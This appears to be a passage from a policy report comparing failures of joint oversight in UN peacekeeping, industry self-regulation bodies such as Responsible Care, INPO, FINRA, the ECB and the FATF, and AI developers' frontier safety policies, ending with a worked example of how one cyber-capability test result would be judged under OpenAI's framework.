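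The failure in Juba, the capital of South Sudan, happened mostly inside the UN's own chain of command. When fighting broke out between government troops and opposition forces in July 2016, the UN mission had authority to use force to protect civilians. It had more than 1,800 infantry from China, Ethiopia, Nepal and India at its main base. Patrick Cammaert, a retired Dutch general who led a special investigation for the UN, found that the four contingents had no unified command and received multiple, sometimes conflicting orders. The force commander had put the Chinese battalion's commander in charge of the base in addition to his own battalion.

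On 11 July, government soldiers attacked a residential compound about a kilometre from the base, where they killed a journalist and raped aid workers. UN staff asked the contingents to send help, but each declined, saying its troops were fully committed. It is unclear whether the contingents lacked troops or were unwilling to send them. In either case, the conflicting orders came from UN officers, so the troops would have faced the same confusion even if their governments had given up all national powers over them.

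Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, dismissed the force commander, a Kenyan general. Kenya then withdrew its roughly one thousand soldiers from the mission, although its infantry had not been at fault, and agreed only in early 2017 to send troops back. The Juba case supports the delegation model's assumption that a joint body can seldom punish its members' officers without doing itself too much harm.

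### The 2014 evaluation of civilian protection

*Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates* (2014), by the UN's internal auditors, the Office of Internal Oversight Services, covered eight of the nine missions that then had such mandates. The evaluators conducted 170 interviews, sent each mission a questionnaire and analysed how missions had responded to attacks.

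The Secretary-General's reports from 2010 to 2013 included 507 incidents involving civilians. Missions reported an immediate response to 101 of them, or 20 per cent. They reported no response during any of the ten deadliest attacks, which together killed more than 2,200 people. Only four missions said they had ever fired a warning shot, and only three said they had ever fired to kill.

The 80 per cent without a reported response does not measure how often peacekeepers disobeyed orders or mandates, because in most cases no peacekeepers were at the scene or reached it during the attack, and a mission may sometimes have responded without reporting it. The count also leaves out attacks that peacekeepers deterred by being nearby. In December 2011, for example, about 8,000 armed young men approached the town of Pibor in South Sudan after destroying a neighbouring one. The UN mission positioned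 armoured vehicles in their path, and they withdrew.

Response rates were below 10 per cent in Haiti and South Sudan, 26 per cent in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 68 per cent in Abyei, a disputed area between Sudan and South Sudan. Nearly all the soldiers in Abyei came from Ethiopia, so their commander had only one government to deal with. That may have helped, but Abyei is also small, which makes it easier to reach an attack in time.

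The evaluators' main finding about command was that a second line of command ran from contingents to their capitals. Interviewees in governments, at UN headquarters and in the missions consistently described it. Some governments imposed written or unwritten caveats that in effect ruled out the use of force. Commanders routinely asked their capitals about UN orders and followed the advice, even when it contradicted the force commander. Several commanders confirmed this, including some from a country that other interviewees had named. Their accounts are stronger evidence than complaints from headquarters, because the commanders were admitting to something that UN policy forbids.

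The evaluators knew of no case in which a mission had told the Security Council, or mentioned in a routine report to headquarters, that a unit had failed to carry out an order. Officers reportedly preferred to keep "harmonious relations" with the contingents.

The UN's peacekeeping and field support departments answered that such problems were "exceedingly rare". But if missions did not report refusals, the departments had little way of knowing how rare they were. The evaluators had no count of refusals either, so the dispute is unresolved. The departments also objected that the evaluators had defined the use of force too narrowly, leaving out work such as escorting civilians to safety. This is a fair objection to the finding that missions almost never used force, but it doesn't affect the 20 per cent figure, which included any political or military intervention during an attack.

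The evaluators' draft recommended that missions report every failure to follow orders on protecting civilians, and that headquarters regularly tell the Security Council how it had dealt with each case. The departments strongly opposed this. In the final version, missions must still report to headquarters, but the Secretary-General "may consider" informing the Council when the problem is systemic or material. A three-yearly review in 2017 again treated weak responses as a central issue. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services' *Inspection of the performance of missions' operational responses to Protection of Civilians* (2018) followed up in four of the five largest missions.

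### What the troop contributors said

The governments that supplied the soldiers told the evaluators that the risk to peacekeepers had gradually risen beyond what they were willing to accept. In their view, prevention and political work protected people better than buying tanks for peacekeepers, and troops should use force only to defend themselves. One government disagreed and said that soldiers should use force to protect civilians as a last resort. The governments also disagreed about what counted as an "imminent threat" to civilians.

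Many peacekeepers also thought they lacked the means to use force. Missions told the evaluators that they were short of firepower and aircraft, that armed groups outnumbered them and that they had too much ground to cover. The missions in Darfur and South Sudan seemed to have ruled out force as unrealistic. The evaluators did not check these claims because they had not set out to study resources. They did find that no peacekeeper appeared to have died while standing between attackers and civilians, but peacekeepers hardly ever tried this, so the finding is only weak evidence that the danger was smaller than contributors feared.

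Individual soldiers had their own reasons to hold back. In a confidential UN survey in 2013, troops said they feared a court martial, being sent home, losing pay or prosecution by the International Criminal Court if they used too much force. One interviewee told the evaluators, "There are penalties for action, but no penalties for inaction". In the delegation model, soldiers who expect heavy punishment for acting and almost none for refusing would be just as passive even if no government had ever issued a caveat.

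The contributors' objection is strongest where the Security Council asked for much more than it funded, as it did with the safe areas. It is weaker for Goma, in the eastern Congo, where UN troops did not use force as M23 rebels took the city in November 2012. UN leaders made the legal argument that the troops could act only in support of the Congolese army, which had fled, although the mission also had a general mandate to protect civilians. The real reason may have been a shortage of troops.

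### Five ways to fail, and a sixth

Sorted by what went wrong, these failures give national rules a smaller role than the complaints about caveats might suggest.

| What went wrong | Clearest case | Part played by retained national rules |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A Nordic battalion would not go to Srebrenica in 1993 | Decisive, because Sweden's government instructed its commander |
| Delay | Air support at Srebrenica in 1995 | Small before the town fell |
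| Contradictory orders | Juba in 2016 | Small, because UN officers gave the orders |
| Undeclared limits | Unwritten caveats in the missions evaluated in 2014 | Probably large, but nobody has counted |
| A mandate beyond the means | The safe areas in Bosnia | Indirect, because governments set the task and withheld the troops |
| Separate action by a member | The Mogadishu raid in 1993 | Decisive |

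The Nordic battalion's refusal is the clearest breach of a UN order in the table and probably did the least damage. In September 1993, UNPROFOR's force commander reported that he had ordered part of the battalion to replace the Canadians in Srebrenica and that its commander had refused on instructions from Stockholm. The force commander therefore knew the battalion would not go, and he kept the Canadians in place until the Dutch arrived in January 1994. Serb obstruction caused much of that wait. The air support requests that staff officers discouraged in July 1995 were less visible. When the Security Council asked on 10 July for a chronology of such requests, the UN official briefing it apparently did not know about the earlier ones.

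Žepa, a nearby safe area, gives a rough check on how much coordination mattered at Srebrenica. It had the same mandate and rules for air power, and about 120 Ukrainian soldiers were stationed there. The Serbs announced their plans for Žepa in public, so the attack surprised nobody. Žepa still fell later in July. Annan concluded that the international community could do nothing but accept its fall. This suggests that faster paperwork would not have saved Srebrenica unless governments had also been willing to fight for it. The comparison is imperfect because the Serbs had already learned at Srebrenica how little resistance to expect.

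The categories also overlap. A government that thinks a mandate is hopeless may issue an unwritten caveat, which its officers present as a shortage of vehicles. An inquiry can establish that the vehicles did not leave, and sometimes who kept them back, but to find out why, it usually has to rely on testimony from people who want to avoid blame.

### When divided command worked

Within weeks of Srebrenica's fall, the UN and NATO used air power decisively without abolishing the dual key. Ministers from the main countries involved met in London on 21 July 1995 and warned that an attack on Goražde would bring a substantial response. NATO's council then authorised air strikes across a wider area for as long as UN and NATO military commanders both thought necessary. On 1 August it extended this authorisation to the safe areas of Sarajevo, Tuzla and Bihać. Akashi worried that the new rules would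 make air strikes almost automatic, but Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali supported the rules and delegated the UN's key to the force commander, so decisions no longer had to pass through civilian officials.

On 28 August, shells hit a crowded marketplace in Sarajevo. Both commanders agreed to act, and NATO began a bombing campaign, Operation Deliberate Force, two days later. UNPROFOR's new, heavily armed rapid reaction force joined in from the ground. The governments kept full command of their aircraft and soldiers throughout. Annan, who had earlier argued against such action, judged that it helped to end the war.

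The UN and NATO still both had to approve an attack, but one officer now made the UN's decision, and the two organisations had agreed beforehand what would justify one. Other changes may well have mattered more than the new procedure. The loss of Srebrenica and Žepa left fewer UN soldiers for the Serbs to take hostage, governments had become more willing to fight, and the Croatian army was winning on the ground. Still, the campaign shows that a joint operation can act even when countries retain command of their own forces and a dual key is in place.

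In March 2013, the Security Council created a Force Intervention Brigade inside the existing UN mission in the eastern Congo and authorised it to conduct "targeted offensive operations". South Africa, Tanzania and Malawi supplied the troops and kept full command of them. The mission publicly told the M23 rebels to disarm or face force, and the movement was defeated before the end of the year. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services took this as a sign that a clear mandate matters most in how a mission uses force. But the brigade also brought fresh troops, and donors were putting heavy pressure on Rwanda, which UN experts had accused of backing the rebels, so the wording of the mandate can't be the only reason for the defeat.

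The three governments had also volunteered for an offensive task, while the mission's older contingents had arrived with a different understanding. Several troop contributors insisted that the brigade's role stay separate from traditional peacekeeping. The mission's leaders adopted the slogan "One Mandate, One Mission, One Force", but some of their staff still doubted it.

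## Studies of industries and supervisors that oversee one another

Some industries have better records of their members' conduct than UN missions do. American chemical plants above a certain size report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not their owners belong to a trade association, so researchers can compare members with similar non-members. The evidence on nuclear plants, stockbrokers, banks and national rules against money laundering is less tidy, but it also covers many members over many years.

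### Chemical companies

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In the United States, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and the industry's own polls suggested that most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the main American trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. This fits what Nash noticed when comparing trade associations, that they impose environmental codes on their members only where the public thinks an industry is unsafe or can't be trusted.

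Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. A company had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but could choose its own target and method. Each year it graded its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did in the programme's first decade, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

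King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. They weighted reported emissions of 246 toxic chemicals from 1987 to 1996 by toxicity and estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. Each plant's score was the difference between its emissions and that estimate. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies, including 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

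The companies that joined already tended to work in more polluting parts of the industry and to emit more than others in the same part. After 1990 their scores improved slightly more slowly than those of non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation in companies' yearly changes. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. That method removes lasting differences between companies, but its estimate of the effect of membership relies only on the few that joined or left. None of their estimates suggested that members improved faster.

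The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in this period, so a member could truthfully report progress while falling behind non-members. In the company-level estimates, the yearly rate of reduction rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members.

King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have worked as a smoke screen. If a careful company and a careless one both faced public pressure without the programme, they would probably respond differently, and regulators and neighbours could learn something from the difference. Once both have signed the same ten principles, they look alike. The careless company shares the good reputation, and after an accident it can tell a court that it followed accepted practice. The careful company gets less credit for its effort. Membership protects careless companies only as long as outsiders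 can't easily judge each company separately. Emissions data were public in this case, but the two researchers had to do a good deal of work to turn them into a fair comparison.

Struggling companies may also have joined to get help, which would make members look bad even if the programme did them good. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to address this using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For instance, if regulators in New Jersey put pressure on one of Dow Chemical's plants, Dow may become more likely to join, but that pressure shouldn't directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to equivalent plants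 outside the programme. Plants in general were cutting pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase is equivalent to losing roughly four years of ordinary progress.

The method fails if what Dow learns in New Jersey also helps it clean up in Louisiana. The size of the estimate is also less certain than its direction. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and mostly found no average effect on pollution per employee, though a few of its estimates showed an increase of 7 to 9 per cent. Neither the draft nor the later version gives any sign that the programme made the average member cleaner.

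In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), the same two economists used similar methods on 2,963 plants and found that membership, by contrast, reduced accidents. One plausible reason is that an explosion is expensive for the company that causes it, so following other members' advice can save it money, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. The coordination games would also predict this result, since penalties matter most where a player gains by letting the others down.

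The programme has since changed. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative answered the criticism by citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member needed independent certification. King wrote for the Tuck School of Business that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. The emissions data in the two pollution studies end in 1996 and 2001, so they can't show whether certification worked. Certification should make it harder for companies to claim procedures they don't have. But a certifier mainly checks how a company manages its risks, and a plant with good procedures can still emit more than its neighbours.

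### Nuclear plants

American nuclear utilities faced a similar problem after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, because an accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all of them. That December, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of the institute, Rees credits it with surprising success in self-regulation.

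The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, described how INPO's inspections worked in about 2010. A team of around 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of them were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that one inspection. They spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant and up to two more on the report. INPO discouraged box-ticking, and its inspectors watched how operators behaved, including in simulated emergencies.

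INPO then gave each site a confidential grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a dinner, INPO publicly congratulated only the plants with a 1. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4.

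The grades also affected insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, could look at the grades and charged better plants less. A utility that left INPO had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its cover. No utility had tried this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator with the power to close a plant, met INPO four times a year and heard from it about serious problems at particular sites.

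The best-known test of these arrangements was Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter that Austin (1988), a Philadelphia Electric executive, forwarded to the NRC. INPO's inspectors reported declining performance in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant a grade of 5, and Pate warned the chief executive in writing that its standards were "unacceptably low". The grade improved to 4 after the October 1986 inspection. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on duty.

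According to the National Commission, INPO's concerns prompted that order, but Pate's letter describes a smaller role for INPO. Philadelphia Electric had hired six engineers from General Electric in late 1986 to make the control room more professional. The engineers told the company what they saw, without result, and then went to the NRC. The National Commission also says that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for more than a year after it got one. More than two years of private warnings and pressure from other executives did not stop operators from sleeping at the controls.

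INPO was more effective after the shutdown. In December 1987 Philadelphia Electric refused to show it the interviews from an internal investigation, but relented when Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to see them. The interviews described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. Pate wrote to the company's directors that nobody at head office had been held accountable for the failure, and asked that his letter also go to the co-owners, the insurer and the NRC. Several top executives lost their jobs. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, including its share of a $1.25 million fine that was then the largest in NRC history. The fine was a very small part of that cost, and only the NRC could impose either the fine or the shutdown.

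American nuclear plants have had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns since the 1980s, and INPO probably contributed to the decline. Nobody can say how much, because every utility belonged to INPO, which leaves no non-members for comparison, and because the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, add that the industry had few companies and that regulation limited competition among them, so a company lost little by helping a weak rival.

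Critics doubt that the regulator stayed independent enough to do its job. The Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Outsiders can't easily tell, because INPO keeps its grades secret.

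### Brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees American brokerage firms. Thomas (2026) recounts that Google and others have proposed it as the model for an AI standards body. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a firm that it expels has to leave that business.

The firms still write their own procedures for supervising staff, but FINRA makes binding rules, inspects the firms, and can fine, suspend or expel those who break the rules. The Cato Institute describes the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, as the public backstop. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties, and the SEC's decisions can be appealed to the federal courts.

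FINRA also publishes individual brokers' disciplinary records, which provide some of the best evidence on how well the system works. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Egan, Matvos and Seru studied advisers' records from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs as a result, but 44 per cent of these found new ones in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct.

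A public record therefore doesn't keep offenders out of the industry by itself, since some firms will hire them and many customers never check it. FINRA could bar more of them. But the figures don't show that FINRA fails to deter misconduct, because nearly all firms belong to it and nobody knows how brokers would behave without it. The figures also include only misconduct that was detected.

A joint body with strong powers can still miss problems at the edge of its mandate, as ISAF's commands did in Ghormach and FINRA's predecessor did with Allen Stanford's fraud. Stanford sold about $7 billion in fraudulent certificates of deposit issued by his bank in Antigua, partly through an American brokerage firm. A special committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that the predecessor had received several credible warnings from 2003 onwards. Its staff had held back partly because they doubted that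 the certificates counted as securities, and therefore that they had authority to investigate.

FINRA's penalties have limits too. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not sue to collect its fines, so a broker who leaves the industry for good may never pay. In 2024 another appeals court held, in a preliminary ruling on Alpine Securities, that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. Critics object to a private body holding such powers. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites an argument published earlier in the Examiner that such bodies are an "administrative state inside the administrative state", opaque and accountable to nobody. Supporters can answer that the SEC supervises FINRA, and that the Alpine ruling somewhat strengthens that supervision.

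In 2004 the SEC also began a voluntary programme in which large investment banks assessed their own risks. SEC chairman Christopher Cox ended it in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks including Bear Stearns had badly underestimated their exposure to falling house prices. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill cites the episode as a warning about unregulated self-policing.

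### Banks

National bank supervisors inspect and penalise the banks in their own countries, so the difficulty is getting them to act together when a bank operates in several. Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch banking and insurance group, bought a large part of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in 2007 for about €24 billion. Belgium's supervisor coordinated oversight of the whole group, while the Dutch central bank supervised its Dutch operations. The two supervisors had exchanged information for years.

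In late September 2008 other banks stopped lending to Fortis and customers withdrew their money. On the weekend of 27 and 28 September the Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg governments agreed to invest €11.2 billion, each in the part of the bank in its own country. The withdrawals continued, and the agreement lasted less than a week. On 3 October the Dutch government bought the Dutch operations outright for €16.8 billion. Belgium took over the rest of the bank and arranged to sell most of it to the French bank BNP Paribas.

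The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international forum for bank supervisors, examined the case in a 2010 report on cross-border banks. It found that the Belgian and Dutch authorities, despite their long cooperation, had assessed the situation differently and disagreed about its urgency. More meetings might have narrowed that disagreement, but the supervisors also had different interests. Dutch taxpayers would pay for a rescue of the Dutch bank and didn't want their money to cover losses in Brussels. The Belgian government worried that the Dutch would take the healthy parts and leave it with the rest. The two countries had not agreed before the crisis on who would pay.

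Splitting Fortis protected its depositors, so the failure was much less serious than the one at Srebrenica. But the split was rushed and led to legal disputes, and the euro countries later moved supervision of their largest banks to the European Central Bank (ECB). Since November 2014, teams of ECB staff and national supervisors have overseen these banks, which numbered about 120 at the start. The ECB can demand more capital, impose fines and withdraw a bank's licence. National authorities still supervise the smaller banks day to day.

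Before the ECB took over banking supervision, it and the national supervisors examined 130 banks by common standards. They found that the banks had overvalued their assets by €48 billion and that 25 banks were short of capital by a total of about €25 billion. Part of the overvaluation came from applying a stricter shared definition of a bad loan, so not all of it reflects leniency by national supervisors.

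In a working paper, *Supranational Supervision*, Haselmann, Singla and Vig compared loans to the same company from banks under the ECB and banks under national supervisors. Banks under the ECB had to hold more capital against the same borrower. National supervisors had apparently been easier on their larger banks. But risky lending then shifted towards smaller banks, which remained under national supervision, and the large banks' risk models became less informative. A stricter joint body may therefore move some of the risk to institutions it doesn't supervise.

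### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has much less formal power than FINRA or the ECB. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and it now has about 40 members. Its 40 recommendations aren't a treaty, and each country writes its own laws. But through regional bodies, more than 200 countries and territories have agreed to follow the standards and let other countries check their compliance.

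In these inspections, called mutual evaluations, officials from several countries read the laws of the country under review and then visit for two weeks or more to question its police, regulators and banks. They grade the country on each recommendation and give 11 separate grades for how well its system works in practice. The country can dispute the draft report before the members discuss it, and the final version is public.

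A country with poor results usually gets a year to improve. If it does too little, the FATF can put it on a public "grey list" with an agreed plan and deadlines. The FATF also keeps a separate "black list" of countries, such as Iran and North Korea, against which it asks others to take special precautions. The FATF collects no fines, and the pressure comes largely from banks, which may ask a listed country's customers for more paperwork, charge them more or stop dealing with them.

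In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse compared how soon listed and unlisted countries adopted laws making it a crime to finance terrorism. Listed countries acted faster, and the effect of listing was stronger in countries more integrated into international markets. The second result is what one would expect if banks and investors were doing the enforcing. If listing worked only through embarrassment, a country's need for foreign capital should make less difference.

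In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. Some of this very large effect may come from other troubles that listed countries had at the time.

Passing a law is also easier than applying it. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had adequate laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that they were doing much worse at making them work. Downs and colleagues' warning about easy promises applies here, since a government that wants to leave the list has good reason to choose the easiest reforms that will satisfy the assessors. Morse's findings show that public listing changes laws, but its effect on money laundering is much harder to measure because nobody has a reliable figure for how much laundering there is.

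The lists don't put equal pressure on every country. In 2016 the United States got the lowest grade on the recommendation about identifying who really owns companies, yet it never appeared on a list. This may not have been favouritism, because the criteria for listing depend on a country's overall results. But the members wrote those criteria, and banks could hardly stop dealing with the United States even if it were listed.

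### The five compared

| Joint body | Entry | Inspection | Disclosure | Penalty | Public backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | Voluntary, through the trade association | Companies assessed themselves | Scores went to the association | Expulsion, not used in the first decade | None |
| INPO | All nuclear utilities, with pressure from their insurer | Teams from INPO and other utilities | Grades to chief executives, with access for the insurer | Peer pressure and higher premiums | NRC could close a plant |
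| FINRA | Required by law | FINRA's own examiners | Public disciplinary records | Fines, suspension, expulsion | SEC reviews rules and penalties |
| ECB supervision | Required by law for large euro-area banks | Joint ECB and national teams | Mostly confidential | More capital, fines, loss of licence | EU law |
| FATF | Voluntary, but hard to refuse | Officials from other countries | Public reports and lists | Listing, which banks and investors act on | Member governments, without a treaty |

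The early form of Responsible Care was the only one of the five cases without outside inspection, and it had the worst measured results. It also lacked a serious penalty and a public regulator behind it. These features tend to occur together, so five cases aren't enough to tell whether inspection makes the difference. INPO shows that inspectors can come from within the industry and that grades can have some influence without being public. Peach Bottom suggests that this influence is weak when a company's leaders don't care what their peers think.

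In several of these cases, someone outside the joint body imposes the heavy penalty. An insurer raises the premium, the NRC closes the plant, or a foreign bank drops a customer. A joint body that depends on its members too much to punish them, as the UN found with Kenya in South Sudan, can still pass information to an outsider who doesn't depend on them. This requires an outsider with the power and will to act. The Tuck School of Business reports a similar conclusion from King's research, that effective programmes tend to rely on pressure from regulators or campaigners and on impartial checks.

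### Who joined, and what joining did

Researchers can't assign companies to a trade association at random, so they need other ways to separate a joint body's effect from existing differences between members and non-members. Adjusting for size and sector, as King and Lenox did, removes only measured differences. Comparing each company with itself over time removes differences that stay constant, but works only if enough companies join or leave. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's approach requires a factor that influences joining but has no other connection with the outcome, and nobody can fully prove that a factor meets this condition. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that, in the wider literature on voluntary programmes, some researchers find clear benefits and others find none, or harm.

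The joint body may also change the comparison group. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care could have turned public attention towards companies outside it and pushed them to clean up. Members would then look worse even though the programme had reduced pollution overall. With the FATF, an unlisted country may pass a law because it is afraid of being listed next. Comparing it with listed countries would then understate what the lists achieve.

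When almost every firm in an industry belongs to the oversight body, as with INPO and FINRA, researchers have no outsiders to compare members with, but they can look for differences in how members are treated. The clearest example comes from American state-chartered banks, many of which federal and state supervisors inspect in turn on a fixed schedule, so neither the bank nor the supervisor chooses whose turn it is. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), found that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and that state supervisors partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. The same bank under the same rules was therefore rated differently depending on who inspected it. The fixed schedule makes it hard to attribute this to differences between banks, but it doesn't show which supervisor was right.

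## AI developers' written safety policies compared

Unlike American bank inspectors, who worked from the same rules, AI developers have no common rulebook. Each company writes its own frontier safety policy, tests its own models against it and decides for itself when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the broadest comparison of these policies, with extracts from twelve companies' texts. METR, a research organisation, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so it has some stake in their success, but readers can check its extracts against the originals. The first two rows of the table come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The other three come from METR's December 2025 edition, and any of those companies may have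 revised its text since.

| Company | Policy | Severe risks covered | When it would stop development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | At "Critical" capability, until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Only for its most capable models, and depending on competitors |
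| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) | Conditions listed |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | At the critical threshold, if it cannot reduce the risk |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including cyberattacks and weapons, and loss of control | No conditions listed |

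All twelve policies in METR's comparison contain safeguards for released models, nine contain capability thresholds and eight contain conditions for halting development. METR counted a policy if the promise appeared in its text, so the counts are a poor measure of how demanding the promises are. The count of eight is also out of date, because it includes Anthropic based on an earlier version of its policy. Anthropic rewrote its promise about halting development about two months after METR's comparison.

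The companies also set different thresholds for severe harm. OpenAI's threshold is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic gives no figure but lists existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples.

Even where two policies cover the same risk, their thresholds can be some way apart. Both companies worry about AI that speeds up AI research. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical capability is whether a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. Anthropic uses a doubling of the pace of progress, measured against the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to the work. Suppose AI made progress run at three times the 2024 pace, and the 2024 pace was also Anthropic's baseline. Anthropic's threshold would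 then apply and this OpenAI test would not. (Each company has a second test, roughly whether AI can replace its researchers, which might give a different answer.)

Anthropic has revised its version of this threshold twice since February 2026 and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July. Most of the changes were small, but anyone coordinating with Anthropic would have to keep rereading the policy.

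OpenAI requires safeguards at two levels of capability. A model with High capability in cyberattacks or biology needs protection against misuse before release, and one with Critical capability needs safeguards during development as well. Anthropic used to list the controls required at each level of risk but found these lists "overly rigid". It now promises to keep its existing protections, including programs that screen for dangerous requests. Beyond those, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make that the risk is low. It concedes that companies may differ widely on what counts as a good argument.

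### Who decides, who checks and who hears about it

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from the company's leaders reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. Senior management can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the decision if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also keep the final decision inside the company.

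Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to get outside review. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI brings in third parties to test a model if it thinks the release warrants it and suitable testers are available. It has since gone further in practice. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced an OpenAI pilot with four outside organisations, including METR. Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk report only when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't judge its conclusions, or when the trust demands one. The reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and are free to publish their criticisms, so any review could be quite rigorous.

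Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to warn its competitors when a test finds something alarming. OpenAI commits to publishing information about its results for major releases. Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months. It also commits to publishing an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses much greater risks, of certain kinds, than any it has analysed publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that it aimed to tell government authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to the public. A rival would therefore probably learn of a danger from a publication weeks later. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement similarly learn after the fact that another country has approved a sale they had refused.

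### One cyber result under three policies

Suppose a company tests an unreleased model on copies of 20 real, well-protected computer systems. Using ordinary hacking tools and no human help, the model finds previously unknown flaws, some minor and some severe, in 12 of the systems and writes working attacks that exploit the flaws.

Under OpenAI's framework, this result clearly reaches High, because the model has automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws. The company would need tight security, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model itself before using it widely in-house. It is less clear whether the result also reaches Critical, which requires working attacks "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The Safety Advisory Group would have to decide whether 12 counts as "many" and whether a copied system counts as a real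 one, and it could ask for more tests first. If it decided on Critical and management agreed, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, which the 2025 text doesn't define.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in a model called Astra. After gathering more evidence, OpenAI placed the model at that level on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The judgement took about three and a half weeks, even though the company was using its own framework and had full access to the model.

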